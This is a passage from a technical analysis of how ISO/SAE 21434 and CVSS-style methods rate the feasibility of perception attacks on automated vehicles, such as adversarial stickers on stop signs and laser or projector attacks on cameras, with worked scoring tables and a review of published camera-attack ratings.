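The whole result therefore depends on the label for the vector, and the definitions of the four labels assume an attacker who wants to get into a computer. In Google Cloud's summary of the CVSS wording, a physical attacker must "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable component", while a local attacker uses "read/write/execute capabilities" on a component that they do not reach over a network. Adjacent and network attacks both go through the network stack, the software layers that handle a device's communications. An adjacent attacker must be on a nearby or shared network. *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* lists Bluetooth and Wi-Fi (IEEE 802.11) as examples. A network attacker can be anywhere, "up to and including the entire Internet".

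The sticker does not meet the definition of "physical", although somebody has to walk up to a sign and attach it. The vulnerable component is the taxi's camera and detection software, which the attacker never touches. Tape over the camera lens would meet the definition, even though it takes similar effort on the spot.

The local label fits slightly better in one respect. CVSS also counts an attack as local if the attacker tricks a user into opening a malicious document. Like that document, the altered sign is harmful input that the victim's own software reads in normal operation. The analogy is imperfect because the camera captures every sign it passes, so nobody in the taxi has to be tricked, and because the attacker gains no ability to read, write or run anything on the vehicle's computers.

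A laser aimed at a lidar fits the labels no better. The attacker stands beside the road and touches neither the car nor anything attached to it, so the physical label does not apply. The adjacent and network labels do not apply either, because a lidar receives light directly from its surroundings and has no network protocol on that side. An attack with a radar transmitter comes closest to the adjacent label, since its operator, like a Wi-Fi attacker, sends radio waves to a receiver within range. However, a radar receiver measures echoes rather than decoding messages, so it has no sender to authenticate, as a Wi-Fi receiver can with a password.

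An analyst could also set the CVSS wording aside and use distance, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, but could then defend any of three distances. The person who attached the sticker had to stand next to the sign to do so. That person may be in another city when the taxi arrives, while the sticker itself is a few metres from the taxi.

### How published analyses have labelled sensors

*STRIDE threat model-based framework for assessing the vulnerabilities of modern vehicles* (Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel, 2023) assigns the network vector to an attack in which a criminal covers a lane-keeping camera with tape, shines an intense light at it or replaces it. The paper uses the older CVSS v2.0, whose formula is 20 × access vector × access complexity × authentication. With a network vector (1.0), medium complexity (0.61) and a single login (0.56), the result is 6.83, which is medium on the paper's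 own five-level scale.

The network vector and the login requirement do not fit an attacker with a roll of tape. The mismatch probably comes from the threat list. A modelling tool generated the threats, and the two that Abuabed and colleagues matched to this scenario involve access to the vehicle's wiring or to a device connected to it. Domain experts then estimated the scores for those threats. Removing the login requirement raises the score to 8.59, which is critical on the same scale. Also changing the vector from network to local (0.395) lowers it to 3.39, which is low, so the choice of vector alone moves the same attack by three levels.

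The rating also depends on the CVSS version. CERT/CC's reference page *Attack Vector* shows that the first version distinguished only local from remote attacks. In version 2, an attacker with physical access still counted as local. Version 3 made physical access a separate class, and the low weight of this class produces the cap. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, version 4 keeps the same four vectors and adds a metric for attack requirements. A newer version would therefore not give the sticker a fitting attack vector.

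Ebrahimi and colleagues avoid the question for signs by treating a painted traffic sign as an example of vandalism in an environment that nobody can fully control. They do raise it for lidar, which in their model is an entry point that an attacker can use without first breaking into anything else. Yet they limit their case study to network and adjacent attacks, and the definitions of both vectors assume a network stack.

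### The sticker under each label

No label fits cleanly, so the table below covers all of them. The sticker needs no privileges, and the taxi reads the sign without user interaction, so *P* and *U* are both 0.85. The impact is severe. The last number in each cell is the risk value from the example matrix.

| Label for the sticker | Attack-vector approach | CVSS, low complexity | CVSS, high complexity |
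|---|---|---|---|
| Network | High: 5 | *E* = 3.89, high: 5 | *E* = 2.22, medium: 4 |
| Adjacent | Medium: 4 | *E* = 2.84, medium: 4 | *E* = 1.62, low: 3 |
| Local | Low: 3 | *E* = 2.52, medium: 4 | *E* = 1.44, low: 3 |
| Physical | Very low: 2 | *E* = 0.91, very low: 2 | *E* = 0.52, very low: 2 |

The same sticker on the same sign can have any risk value from 2 to 5. Few analysts would defend the network label for it, but without that row the range is still 2 to 4. The two approaches also give different feasibility ratings under the local label, where the attack-vector approach gives low and the CVSS approach gives medium if the attack complexity is low.

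Complexity is also debatable. The attacker can't control the light, the viewing angle or the detection model in the approaching car, which supports a high rating. The driving simulations by Wang and colleagues also support a high rating for ordinary published patterns, but low complexity is a reasonable choice if the attacker has one of the patterns they redesigned for an approaching car. Choosing low instead of high changes the feasibility rating by one step under every attack vector label except physical, where both scores are well within the lowest band.

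An analyst might also count a passenger starting the trip as user interaction. With a local attack vector and low attack complexity, *E* would then fall from 2.52 to 1.83 and the rating from medium to low. In CVSS, the user interaction metric is meant to cover actions that the attack itself depends on, so ordinary use of the car is a weak reason to lower the score.

Classifying the attack as physical gives it a very low feasibility rating. If the team also rates the impact as major because it expects the victims of the collision to survive, the risk value is 1, and at that level ISO/SAE 21434 allows the manufacturer to omit the detailed development requirements. The attack-potential approach scores the attacker's effort instead and can give a physical attack any of the four feasibility ratings.

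### Why the order makes sense for intrusion

The ranking makes sense for attacks on computers. Somebody who finds a flaw in a car's cellular unit can try it against many cars from a desk, and repeating a failed attempt takes almost no effort. The attacker can also hide by routing the attack through other people's computers. Somebody who has to open a control unit needs to find the car, get into it and work on it unseen for some time, then start again with the next car.

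The CVSS definitions reflect this reasoning. They describe a network attack partly by how many people could attempt it, and more people can attack over the Internet than from within Bluetooth range. The vector is thus a proxy for the number of possible attackers, the effort needed to reach another victim and the chance of getting caught. These usually vary together in an intrusion, so a single label can represent them reasonably well.

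For some attacks on a car's internal systems, the attack-vector rating already differs from the actual difficulty. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) argue in *PSP Framework* that the models in Annex G come from enterprise IT and mislead when engineers apply them to an engine control unit. The person who wants to reprogram that unit is often the car's owner, who has unlimited time and free access to the diagnostic socket in the cabin. A remote attack is harder if the unit has no over-the-air updates, but the attack-vector approach rates the physical attack as harder. Oberti and colleagues cite an industry report in which such reprogramming is common and mostly physical.

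### What changes when the sensor is the interface

The attack-vector ranking is based on an intruder having to get from outside the vehicle to a component inside it, and the vector describes the first part of that route. A perception attack does not need this step, because a camera, lidar or radar is designed to take in signals from anywhere in its field of view, including the attacker's. Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore say that the analysis of in-vehicle systems has to consider attacks that arrive through a component's sensor.

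Distance also affects effort differently in attacks on sensors. A data packet works as well from another continent as from the next street, but light and radio waves spread out and weaken as they travel, and a distant attacker finds it harder to keep a beam on a moving sensor. Using a laser or radar transmitter from farther away therefore tends to require more power, better aim and more expensive equipment. Giving more remote attacks a higher feasibility rating is the wrong way round in these cases.

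The attacker also doesn't have to visit each car separately, because a sticker on one sign can reach many passing cars. That is far fewer cars than a flaw in a cellular unit could reach, but more than the "physical" label suggests.

The most damaging effect is that the manufacturer cannot use the rating to see whether a defence has helped, or to justify paying for one. Breier and Hou point out that, under both approaches, an open debug port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet receives the same rating as a key inside an evaluated secure chip. The equivalent for perception would be a taxi that relies on a single camera and one that checks its camera against a map and a second sensor. If the team labels the sticker as physical, it rates the attack's feasibility as very low for both taxis. The better design might justify a high complexity instead of a low one, but that changes *E* only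 from 0.91 to 0.52.

The ranking can also lead a team to defend against the wrong attack. Suppose the team lists two attack paths that could remove the stop sign from the object list: a sticker, labelled physical, and a laser that dazzles the camera, labelled adjacent. Following the standard's example, it gives the threat scenario the higher of the two ratings, medium, and arrives at a risk value of 4. It then adds an optical filter that defeats the laser. Only the sticker remains, and because its rating is very low, the risk value drops to 2. The filter does nothing to stop an attacker who already preferred the sticker.

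The objection to the attack-vector and CVSS approaches is that they would give the sticker the same rating whether or not its pattern worked. The sticker may still not deserve a high rating, because the attack needs a suitable pattern, and most published patterns have not been tested against complete production vehicles.

### Examples that a company may replace

Defenders of the standard can reply that it doesn't require anyone to rate a sticker this way, since the approaches in Annex G are only examples. A company may keep the attack-vector approach for intrusions and use another for attacks on sensors, or change the weights. Oberti and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say the standard's weights are fixed and can't be tuned.

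In ISO/SAE 21434, the choice among the three approaches to rating attack feasibility is a recommendation (RC-15-11), as are the provisions on each one (RC-15-12 to RC-15-14), so a company may depart from them. Drawing on their experience of assessing companies against the standard, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) argue in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that a company cannot justify a departure just by saying that the approaches are only recommendations. In their view, the approaches count as the state of the technology, so a departure needs a proper argument. A company that applies the attack-vector table unchanged doesn't need such an argument, even if the result makes little sense for the attack in question.

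Röttgermann and colleagues also say the three recommended approaches are unlikely to give the same ratings. Because the attack-vector approach considers only distance, they expect its ratings to differ most from those of the attack-potential approach. An assessor who accepts all three approaches must therefore accept different risk values for the same attack.

Changing the weights does not automatically help with perception attacks either. Oberti and colleagues rebuilt the attack-vector table using the amount of attention that Twitter posts about vehicle tampering received. For engine reprogramming, physical attacks ranked first across all posts, but local attacks through the diagnostic socket ranked first in recent posts. They adjusted the table only for attacks that the vehicle's owner approves, and kept the original values for attacks by outsiders. A sticker attack classed as physical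 would therefore still have a very low feasibility rating.

A more modest remedy would keep the formula and add guidance on how analysts should choose its inputs. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), prepared under a contract between the research organization MITRE and the US Food and Drug Administration, provides such guidance for medical devices. Similar guidance for vehicle sensors could at least state which attack vector to assign to a sticker, a laser and a radar transmitter, so that a supplier and a manufacturer would rate the same attack alike. It would not remove the cap on ratings, because stickers labelled "physical" would still be rated very low, and no perception attack labelled "adjacent" or "local" could be rated high.

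## The attack-potential rating, factor by factor

The third approach in Annex G scores the attacker's effort. An analyst chooses a level for each of five factors, adds up the points and converts the total into one of four feasibility ratings. A higher total means more effort and therefore lower feasibility. An analyst can give the sticker on the stop sign any of the four ratings, depending largely on who they assume put it there.

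### The scale

Breier and Hou reproduce the example values from Annex G.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, more than 6 months 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
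| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The total gives the feasibility rating, and the example matrix then gives the risk value.

| Total | Attack feasibility | Risk value at severe impact | Risk value at major impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | High | 5 | 4 |
| 14–19 | Medium | 4 | 3 |
| 20–24 | Low | 3 | 2 |
| 25 or more | Very low | 2 | 1 |

Totals run from 0 to 57 and are divided unevenly, with high feasibility covering 14 values, medium six and low five. The score for elapsed time jumps by 13 points between one month and six months, more than any other factor can contribute in total. Elapsed time is therefore the only factor that can move an attack out of the high band by itself.

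The jump can skip two ratings. Suppose an attack needs experts from several fields but only public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment. It scores 4 + 8 = 12 (high feasibility) if it takes a month, but 17 + 8 = 25 (very low feasibility) if it takes six weeks.

### Elapsed time

The sticker takes minutes to attach and perhaps weeks or months to develop. Both periods count, because according to Breier and Hou, elapsed time covers finding a vulnerability as well as developing and applying the exploit. The analyst measures them against what experts know on the day of the rating. The first attacker has to carry out every step of the attack path, but once someone publishes a working pattern, later attackers only have to print it and find a sign, so the points for elapsed time fall from 4 or 17 to 0.

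The first attacker may also need less time. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists agentic AI as a new topic in judging the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. (GlobalPlatform is an industry association for secure chips and devices.) If an AI agent helped a proficient attacker finish in a week what would have taken an expert a month, the total would fall by 6 points.

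Analysts should also check which version of the elapsed-time scale they are using. Röttgermann and colleagues give the same values as above for the other four factors and the rating bands, but their elapsed-time row assigns 0 points for a week, 1 for a month, 4 for six months, 10 for three years and 19 for ten years. They cite table I.7 of the standard, but the published edition has no Annex I, so the row probably comes from a draft. With this row, a six-month project is rated 4 points instead of 17.

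### Expertise

Smart-card evaluators use the same names for the levels of expertise, and ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) defines them precisely. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient attacker can follow an available procedure and adjust its parameters if the instructions explain how. An expert can implement a newly published attack from the paper describing it, or adapt a known attack to a specific target.

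Car manufacturers are not bound by these definitions, but they distinguish fairly well between the people who might attack a stop sign. Somebody who downloads and prints an image is a layman. Running published code with good instructions takes a proficient attacker. Rebuilding an attack from a paper, or redesigning it for an approaching car as Wang and colleagues did, takes an expert. The top level applies only if the attack needs experts in strictly different fields. A sticker attack mainly needs expertise in machine learning, so an analyst would have trouble justifying the 8 points for that level.

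ENISA also tells evaluators to rate the difficulty for an outsider, even if their own laboratory already has a procedure for the attack. A manufacturer's security team that has built adversarial patterns before should likewise rate how hard they would be for an outsider to build.

### Knowledge of the item

A white-box attacker develops the pattern with access to the internals of the targeted model, such as its structure and the weights it learned in training, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. The manufacturer normally keeps these internals secret, so an analyst might rate the white-box attacker's knowledge as strictly confidential and add 11 points.

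Knowledge of a supplier's detection model might be worth 3 points instead of 11 if the supplier gives the model to several carmakers under non-disclosure agreements. In ENISA's smart-card scheme, information that a developer shares with other organizations under such an agreement is only "restricted", and the higher levels require tighter control.

It matters more whether the attack needs the secret information at all. "White-box" describes how somebody developed a pattern, but the factor measures the information an attacker has to obtain. If a pattern computed on a freely available detector also fools the taxi's detector, public knowledge is enough and the factor is 0. The white-box rating is justified only if patterns computed on substitute models don't fool the taxi's detector.

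ENISA has a rule for a similar problem. Evaluators sometimes receive special test samples with fewer protections, and the rating includes points for how hard it would be for an attacker to get one. If a "sibling product" with the same useful feature is on public sale, the evaluator must consider it. If nobody has publicly identified it as a substitute, the evaluator uses the level "restricted" to cover the effort of finding and using it. The same reasoning would add 3 points to the sticker attack's rating if the attacker first has to discover which public detector behaves like the taxi's.

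An attacker could also buy a control unit and try to extract the model from it. Breier and Hou cite an attack that extracted the complete software of an instrument cluster in about three days by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage. A computer that runs a detection model may be better protected. If the method worked, the knowledge factor would fall to 0, but the attacker might need specialized equipment, which adds 4. The model's secrecy therefore adds 11 points only if attackers cannot extract the model this way either.

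### Window of opportunity

The window of opportunity on a public road is almost unlimited, because anybody can walk up to the sign and the attacker doesn't need access to the taxi. But the attacker may have to wait for a quiet moment to attach the sticker unobserved, and somebody may remove it before the taxi arrives. "Easy", with 1 point, is a reasonable level for an ordinary junction. At a junction with cameras and frequent inspections, an analyst could defend "moderate", with 4 points.

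The window of opportunity is harder to rate if the attacker uses a light or a laser instead of a sticker. The attacker can stand beside the road for as long as they like, which suggests a rating of "easy", but a car travelling at 30 mph covers the last 45 metres before the sign in about 3.4 seconds, which suggests "difficult". The two ratings differ by 9 points. This conflict hardly arises with a sticker, because the sticker stays in place after the attacker has left.

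Analysts also disagree about the window of opportunity outside perception attacks. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) drew on their first months of applying the standard at an automotive supplier. According to Breier and Hou's summary, Greiner and colleagues argued that the attack-potential approach gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. They proposed modified scales.

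In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that the factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. They estimate it by simulation rather than from expert opinion, using the probability that the attack succeeds. Their case study has one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth, with two scenarios on different UK motorways.

A similar simulation could estimate how long a roadside laser has line of sight to a passing car's sensor. It would help less with a sticker, which may stay in place for days. Kamtam and colleagues also treat the window as an indicator of how likely an attack is. Likelihood is broader than the attacker's access, so a team that adopted this approach would have to avoid counting the attacker's skill or equipment twice.

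### Equipment

A printer and a graphics card should both be rated as standard equipment. ENISA classifies equipment mainly by purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, equipment between €10,000 and €200,000 is specialized, and anything above that is bespoke. Its list of standard tools includes personal computers and high-end graphics cards. It does not include printers, but one that can produce a sticker costs far less than €10,000.

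ENISA counts cloud services as equipment and gives hundreds of PCs linked over the Internet as an example of the specialized level, so an attack that needed this much computing power would get 4 points. Smart-card evaluators count copies of the target as samples, separately from equipment, and give no points for them if an attack needs fewer than ten. Under that rule, a test car would count as a sample, even though it may well cost more than €10,000.

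The attacker's own software is a more likely source of error. An analyst who has already counted the month and the expertise it took to write a program that computes adversarial patterns might count that work again by rating the program as bespoke equipment, which adds 7 points. ENISA allows evaluators to rate such software either as equipment or through time and expertise.

Sources disagree on the level of some tools. Breier and Hou treat devices that disturb a chip's supply voltage as specialized, while ENISA lists workstations for electrical glitches as standard. If an attacker extracts the model from a purchased unit and the whole project takes up to a month, this difference changes the rating: the sticker attack scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 15 (medium feasibility) with specialized equipment and 11 (high feasibility) with standard equipment.

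### Four attackers with the same sticker

The table below scores four attackers who put a sticker on the stop sign. All of them have an easy window of opportunity and use standard equipment. Those who develop the attack are experts, and the follower is a layman who prints a published pattern. The impact is severe, as in the collision at the junction.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
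|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box developer, up to one month | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 22 | Low | 3 |
| Black-box developer, up to one month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Follower, up to one day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |
| White-box developer, up to six months | 17 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 35 | Very low | 2 |

If the team rates the impact as major, the risk values are 2, 4, 4 and 1, in the same order.

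The ratings of the two one-month developers differ only in knowledge of the item, which adds 11 points to the total and lowers the risk value from 5 to 3. An attack that depends on secret information is rated as harder because the attacker must first obtain that information, even though access to the model makes a pattern easier to compute.

The two white-box developers' scores differ only because of elapsed time. The six-month project scores 35, which is very low, but if it used only public knowledge it would score 24, which is low. The very low rating therefore depends on both the long project and the secret knowledge. On the time scale that Röttgermann and colleagues reprint, the six-month project scores 22, which is low, and the one-month project scores 19, which is medium.

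The version of HEAVENS that Röttgermann and colleagues examine leaves out elapsed time because its creators did not consider it a first-order parameter, so the method does not distinguish between one month and six. It gives each of the other factors 0 to 3 points. Both white-box developers score 6, with 2 points for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 1 for window of opportunity. The mapping that Röttgermann and colleagues propose rates this as medium feasibility. The black-box developer scores 3 and the follower 1, and both stay at high feasibility.

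The black-box developer's rating is sensitive to individual scoring choices. Scoring the window as moderate instead of easy would raise the total from 11 to 14, which is medium. Adding 3 points under knowledge for having to find a suitable substitute model would have the same effect. The follower's rating hardly depends on such choices, since even a difficult window would bring the total to only 10.

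All four attackers realize the same threat scenario, so a team that follows the standard's example takes the highest of their ratings. A low rating for the white-box developer then has no effect on the risk value unless the team has a reason to rule out the other two. It is therefore important to list the possible attackers separately. A team that writes only "adversarial sticker" and pictures a research laboratory will get a low or very low rating, and readers will not know which attacker it had in mind.

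Yang, Zhang and colleagues write in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) that manual analyses can be inconsistent, partly because of subjective assumptions. They built a system in which language models construct the attack trees and rate the attack methods. Such a system could apply the same assumptions to every attack, but the manufacturer would still have to decide which attacker to assume.

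### Whether the published pattern works

The follower's score of 1 is valid only if a published pattern makes this particular taxi miss the sign. If it does not, the attack fails and there is no attack path to rate. The five factors measure effort and do not include the chance of success. Without evidence that a printed sticker works, its score reflects only the effort of attaching it to the sign.

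A published success rate is not enough evidence. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, an attacker using one of the older patterns would have failed at normal braking, but one using a redesigned pattern would often have succeeded.

An attacker can also adapt published code to the target, which takes more work than copying a pattern but less than developing one from scratch. A proficient attacker who needs up to a month for this scores 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 8, a high feasibility rating. If the work takes longer than a month, the total rises to 21 and the rating drops to low. The team therefore has to judge both whether existing patterns work and how long it would take to make them effective.

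A manufacturer can test this better than most attackers can. It can print the published patterns, drive the complete system past them and record whether the car still stops. It can also compute patterns on public detectors and test whether they work against its own. If none work, it has some evidence for rating the attack by the effort needed to develop a new pattern. The result holds only until somebody publishes a better pattern or the manufacturer changes the model.

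Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), an evaluation methodology for IT products, tells evaluators to search specialist publications, research papers and conference proceedings for potential vulnerabilities. It warns that readily available information may substantially increase an attacker's potential. A single paper with a printable pattern could have this effect for a sticker attack.

### Identification and exploitation

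In smart card certification, evaluators formally score the first demonstration of an attack separately from its repetition by later attackers. ENISA explains that people who rely on a certificate need to know both how hard an attack is to demonstrate and how hard it is to repeat "once a script is published on the Internet".

Identification is the effort to create the attack and show that it works on the product. It ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the effort to repeat the attack on another copy of the product. Evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using the script, so it often takes less time, expertise and knowledge. ENISA describes full sharing of the script as a worst case, since rival criminal groups might keep their methods to themselves.

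The rule comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) also applies the same two phases to software that handles logins, and notes that creating an attack for the first time generally takes most of the resources and skill. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* applies them to hardware with a protective "security box".

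The smart-card scale was not made for traffic signs, but it shows the effect of the separation. The sticker would score as follows for a black-box developer and a follower.

| Smart-card factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
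| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 |
| Sum | 9 | 5 |

Developing the pattern takes most of the effort. The complete attack includes both phases, so their two sums are added to give a score of 14. In the bands O'Donoghue shows, a product needs at least 16 points to count as resistant to an attacker with basic potential.

So the smart-card method also rates more than the follower. It instead accounts for the ageing of an attack with a date, set by the certification body, after which evaluators stop giving points for the time and expertise spent developing the technique. For the sticker, this would remove 8 points and leave 6.

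Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. Its elapsed time is a single number that covers both phases, so the analyst has to decide whether the attacker still has to do the development work. Two teams that assume different attackers can both be right when one gives a sticker 4 points for time and the other gives the same sticker 0.

Copying the smart-card tables would not be a good solution. O'Donoghue says evaluators use the method where it was never intended to be used, partly because there are few established alternatives. The method concentrates on physical attacks on chips, and counting samples is mostly useful for attacks that destroy them. Analysts could still separate the two phases without adopting the rest. Breier and Hou propose rules for hardware attacks that would specify which attacker the analyst should assume.

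A smart-card evaluator has tried to attack the product in a laboratory. The evaluator must give reasons for the chosen levels, and the developer can challenge them before the certification body decides. Engineers doing a TARA may have only an architecture diagram and have to assume the levels.

### One hardware attack with all four ratings

Breier and Hou demonstrate the effect of these assumptions with an attack on a control unit. The attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at the chip while it checks whether new software is genuine. If the pulse hits the right place at the right moment, it disrupts the check and the unit accepts the attacker's software. Only the ratings for elapsed time and window of opportunity change, while expertise stays at 6, knowledge at 0 and equipment at 4.

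| Attacker | Time | Window | Total | Feasibility | Risk value at major impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker with unlimited access | 17 | 0 | 27 | Very low | 1 |
| Follower who owns the car or has a spare unit | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 4 |
| Follower in a workshop | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| Follower with brief access to somebody else's car | 1 | 10 | 21 | Low | 2 |

The chip and its protection are the same in every row. Publishing the attack removes 16 points. Someone repeating it still needs expertise, because they have to find the right position and timing again for each target. Access then adds as many as 10 points, since a stranger would have to remove the control unit and put it back without the owner noticing.

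Of the other three attacks Breier and Hou rate, two are high or medium depending on the attacker. The third, reading data through an open debugging port, is high for every attacker, with totals from 3 to 13. When an attack is easy for everyone, the analyst's assumptions have little effect on its rating. Breier and Hou chose the factor levels based on published attacks and have not measured whether other analysts would agree.

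The sticker also receives all four ratings, though for partly different reasons, if we include the black-box developer who must search for a substitute model and scores 14. A stranger can reach a road sign about as easily as the taxi's owner can, so the attacker's relationship to the car matters little. The one-month developers' scores differ most in knowledge of the item, which is 0 in every row of the hardware example.

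Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing from their reference values and say its feasibility needs its own interpretation. Their warning about very low feasibility ratings still applies to the sticker. Such a rating implies that the implementation strongly resists the attack, whether or not anyone has checked. If the rating assumes a developer who needs six months and white-box access, it also assumes that no public model can replace the taxi's own and that no published pattern shortens the work.

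## How published camera attacks score

In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Kühr, Hamad and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and Clemson University used the attack-potential approach to rate 38 published attacks on cameras. They gave most stickers and printed objects a risk value of 1 or 2 and several projector and laser attacks a 5. Much of this difference comes from how they adapted the method and from what the researchers who published the attacks assumed about the attacker, so the scores alone don't show that projector and laser attacks are the more urgent problem.

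### The attacks and the camera pipeline

Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on camera security, along with 35 on making cameras more robust against conditions such as bad weather and sensor noise. Four of the security papers only propose defences, which leaves 38 attacks. (The study's text mentions 35 attack papers, but its list of ratings has 38 entries.)

They divide the path of an image into four layers. The first is the physical world, which contains everything in the camera's view. In the sensor layer, light passes through the lens and a chip converts it into digital values. In the data preparation layer, an image signal processor turns these values into a colour image and may scale or compress it. The application layer contains the software that detects objects or plans the vehicle's path.

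Each attack belongs to the layer where it takes effect, which often differs from the layer where it enters. Flickering light, for example, enters through the physical world but takes effect in the sensor layer. Of the 38 attacks, 32 enter through the physical world. The other six need access to the software or to the camera's data connection, so they are not perception attacks.

The selection is a poor sample of research on stickers. Kühr and colleagues chose papers on attacks that exploit part of the camera pipeline or apply to automated vehicles. They left out more generic adversarial patterns and refer readers to existing surveys for those. They also included some work unrelated to cars, such as a 2005 paper on a system that stops people from filming in a room and another on using infrared light to fool face recognition.

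### Changes to the scoring

Kühr and colleagues kept the Annex G points for expertise and equipment, as well as the thresholds for the four feasibility ratings. They changed the other three factors.

**Elapsed time.** They left this factor out because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics, which they think distorts the factor's meaning. The highest possible total falls from 57 to 38 points, while the thresholds stay the same. In effect, every attack gets 0 points for time, the Annex G rating for an attack that takes no more than a day. That rating suits a follower, but the total combines it with points for the knowledge and expertise of the researchers who developed the attack.

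For **knowledge of the item**, a white-box attack gets 11 points, a grey-box attack (with partial knowledge of the system) gets 5, and a black-box attack gets 0. These labels come from the threat model in each original paper, so a pattern computed on a public detector can still get 11 points. Papers also use the labels differently. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Outline of Deception* that attacks computed on one model and transferred to another are commonly called grey-box. Other researchers call the same attacks black-box, which lowers the score from 5 to 0.

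**Window of opportunity.** Kühr and colleagues replaced access to the target with the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack.

| Distance tested | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 100 m | 0 |
| Under 10 m | 1 |
| Under 1 m or under 0.5 m | 4 |
| Under 0.1 m, or remote through software | 10 |

This makes some sense for a loudspeaker that has to be within 10 centimetres of the camera, because it is hard to hold one there on a road. For a sticker, the distance between the sign and the camera does not show how long the attacker has access to the sign. The score also depends on the test site, because a sticker tested in a short corridor would get more points than the same sticker tested in a car park. Remote software attacks get the maximum of 10 points, whereas the attack-vector approach rates network attacks as the easiest.

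The team also changed the impact rating. They kept safety and operational damage, left out financial and privacy damage, and added "accuracy", which records whether the attacker can control the result. A targeted attack, such as one that makes the camera read a stop sign as a particular speed limit, gets a higher impact than an untargeted one. The standard allows additional categories, but impact is meant to describe harm to road users, and a blinded camera that misses a pedestrian can cause the same injuries as a targeted misreading. Kühr and colleagues do not explain how they combine the three categories into one rating.

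### A formula in place of the matrix

To calculate the risk value *R*, Kühr and colleagues number the four levels of impact *I* and feasibility *F* from 1 to 4. They print the following formula:

*R* = max(round(*I* × *F* / 16) × 5, 1)

Taken literally, it can only produce a 1 or a 5, because it rounds a fraction to 0 or 1 before multiplying by five. Their ratings contain all five values, and their risk matrix matches a version that multiplies first:

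*R* = max(round(5 × *I* × *F* / 16), 1)

For a severe impact with very low feasibility, this gives 5 × 4 × 1 / 16 = 1.25, which rounds to 1, while the example matrix in the standard gives 2. The same difference occurs for a moderate impact with low feasibility, which also comes to 1.25. The other fourteen combinations match the matrix.

The formula depends only on the product of the two ratings, so a severe impact with very low feasibility counts the same as a moderate impact with low feasibility. Unlike the example matrix, it can therefore give a severe impact the lowest risk value. For example, Kühr and colleagues gave a severe impact and a risk value of 1 to an attack that manipulates camera and lidar data together in the car's software. The standard permits formulas as well as matrices, but a manufacturer that adopted this formula could omit the detailed development requirements for some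 severe damage scenarios.

### Ratings by type of attack

Of the 38 attacks, 13 have a risk value of 1 or 2, 12 have a value of 3, and 13 have a value of 4 or 5. The table groups these values by the study's eight attack classes.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Risk value of each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic physical distortion | Projects or displays an image | 1, 3, 5, 5 |
| Static physical distortion | Uses a sticker, printed image, patterned surface or 3D-printed object | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
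| Targeted light | Aims a laser or lamp at the camera or at an object | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Invasive environmental influence | Disturbs the camera with sound or electromagnetic interference | 1, 1, 3 |
| Rolling shutter | Uses controlled light to create stripes in the image | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Image processing | Exploits a step such as image scaling, or manipulates the image data | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
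| Digital distortion | Adds a computed disturbance aimed at the driving software | 1, 3, 4 |
| Timing | Slows down the processing of images | 1 |

**Stickers and printed objects.** Kühr and colleagues rated the impact of most of these attacks as major or severe. The risk values are mostly low because the attacks have low or very low feasibility. These attacks usually require white-box knowledge, specialized equipment or expert skills. A 3D-printed object that a classifier misidentifies from many angles has a risk value of 1, partly because its developers tested it from less than a metre away. One attack in this class has a risk value of 4. It is a black-box attack that uses standard equipment and exploits the moiré effect, the interference that appears when the camera's grid of light-sensitive elements captures a fine pattern.

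**Projectors and lasers.** Two attacks that project an image into the scene have a risk value of 5 because their impact is severe and their feasibility is high. Both are black-box attacks that need specialized equipment (4 points) and an expert (6 points). Distance adds 0 or 1 point, so their feasibility totals are 10 and 11. A laser attack on traffic lights, which worked from 10 metres or more, also has a risk value of 5. Another laser attack, aimed at other objects in the scene, has a risk value of 4 and needs only standard equipment and little expertise.

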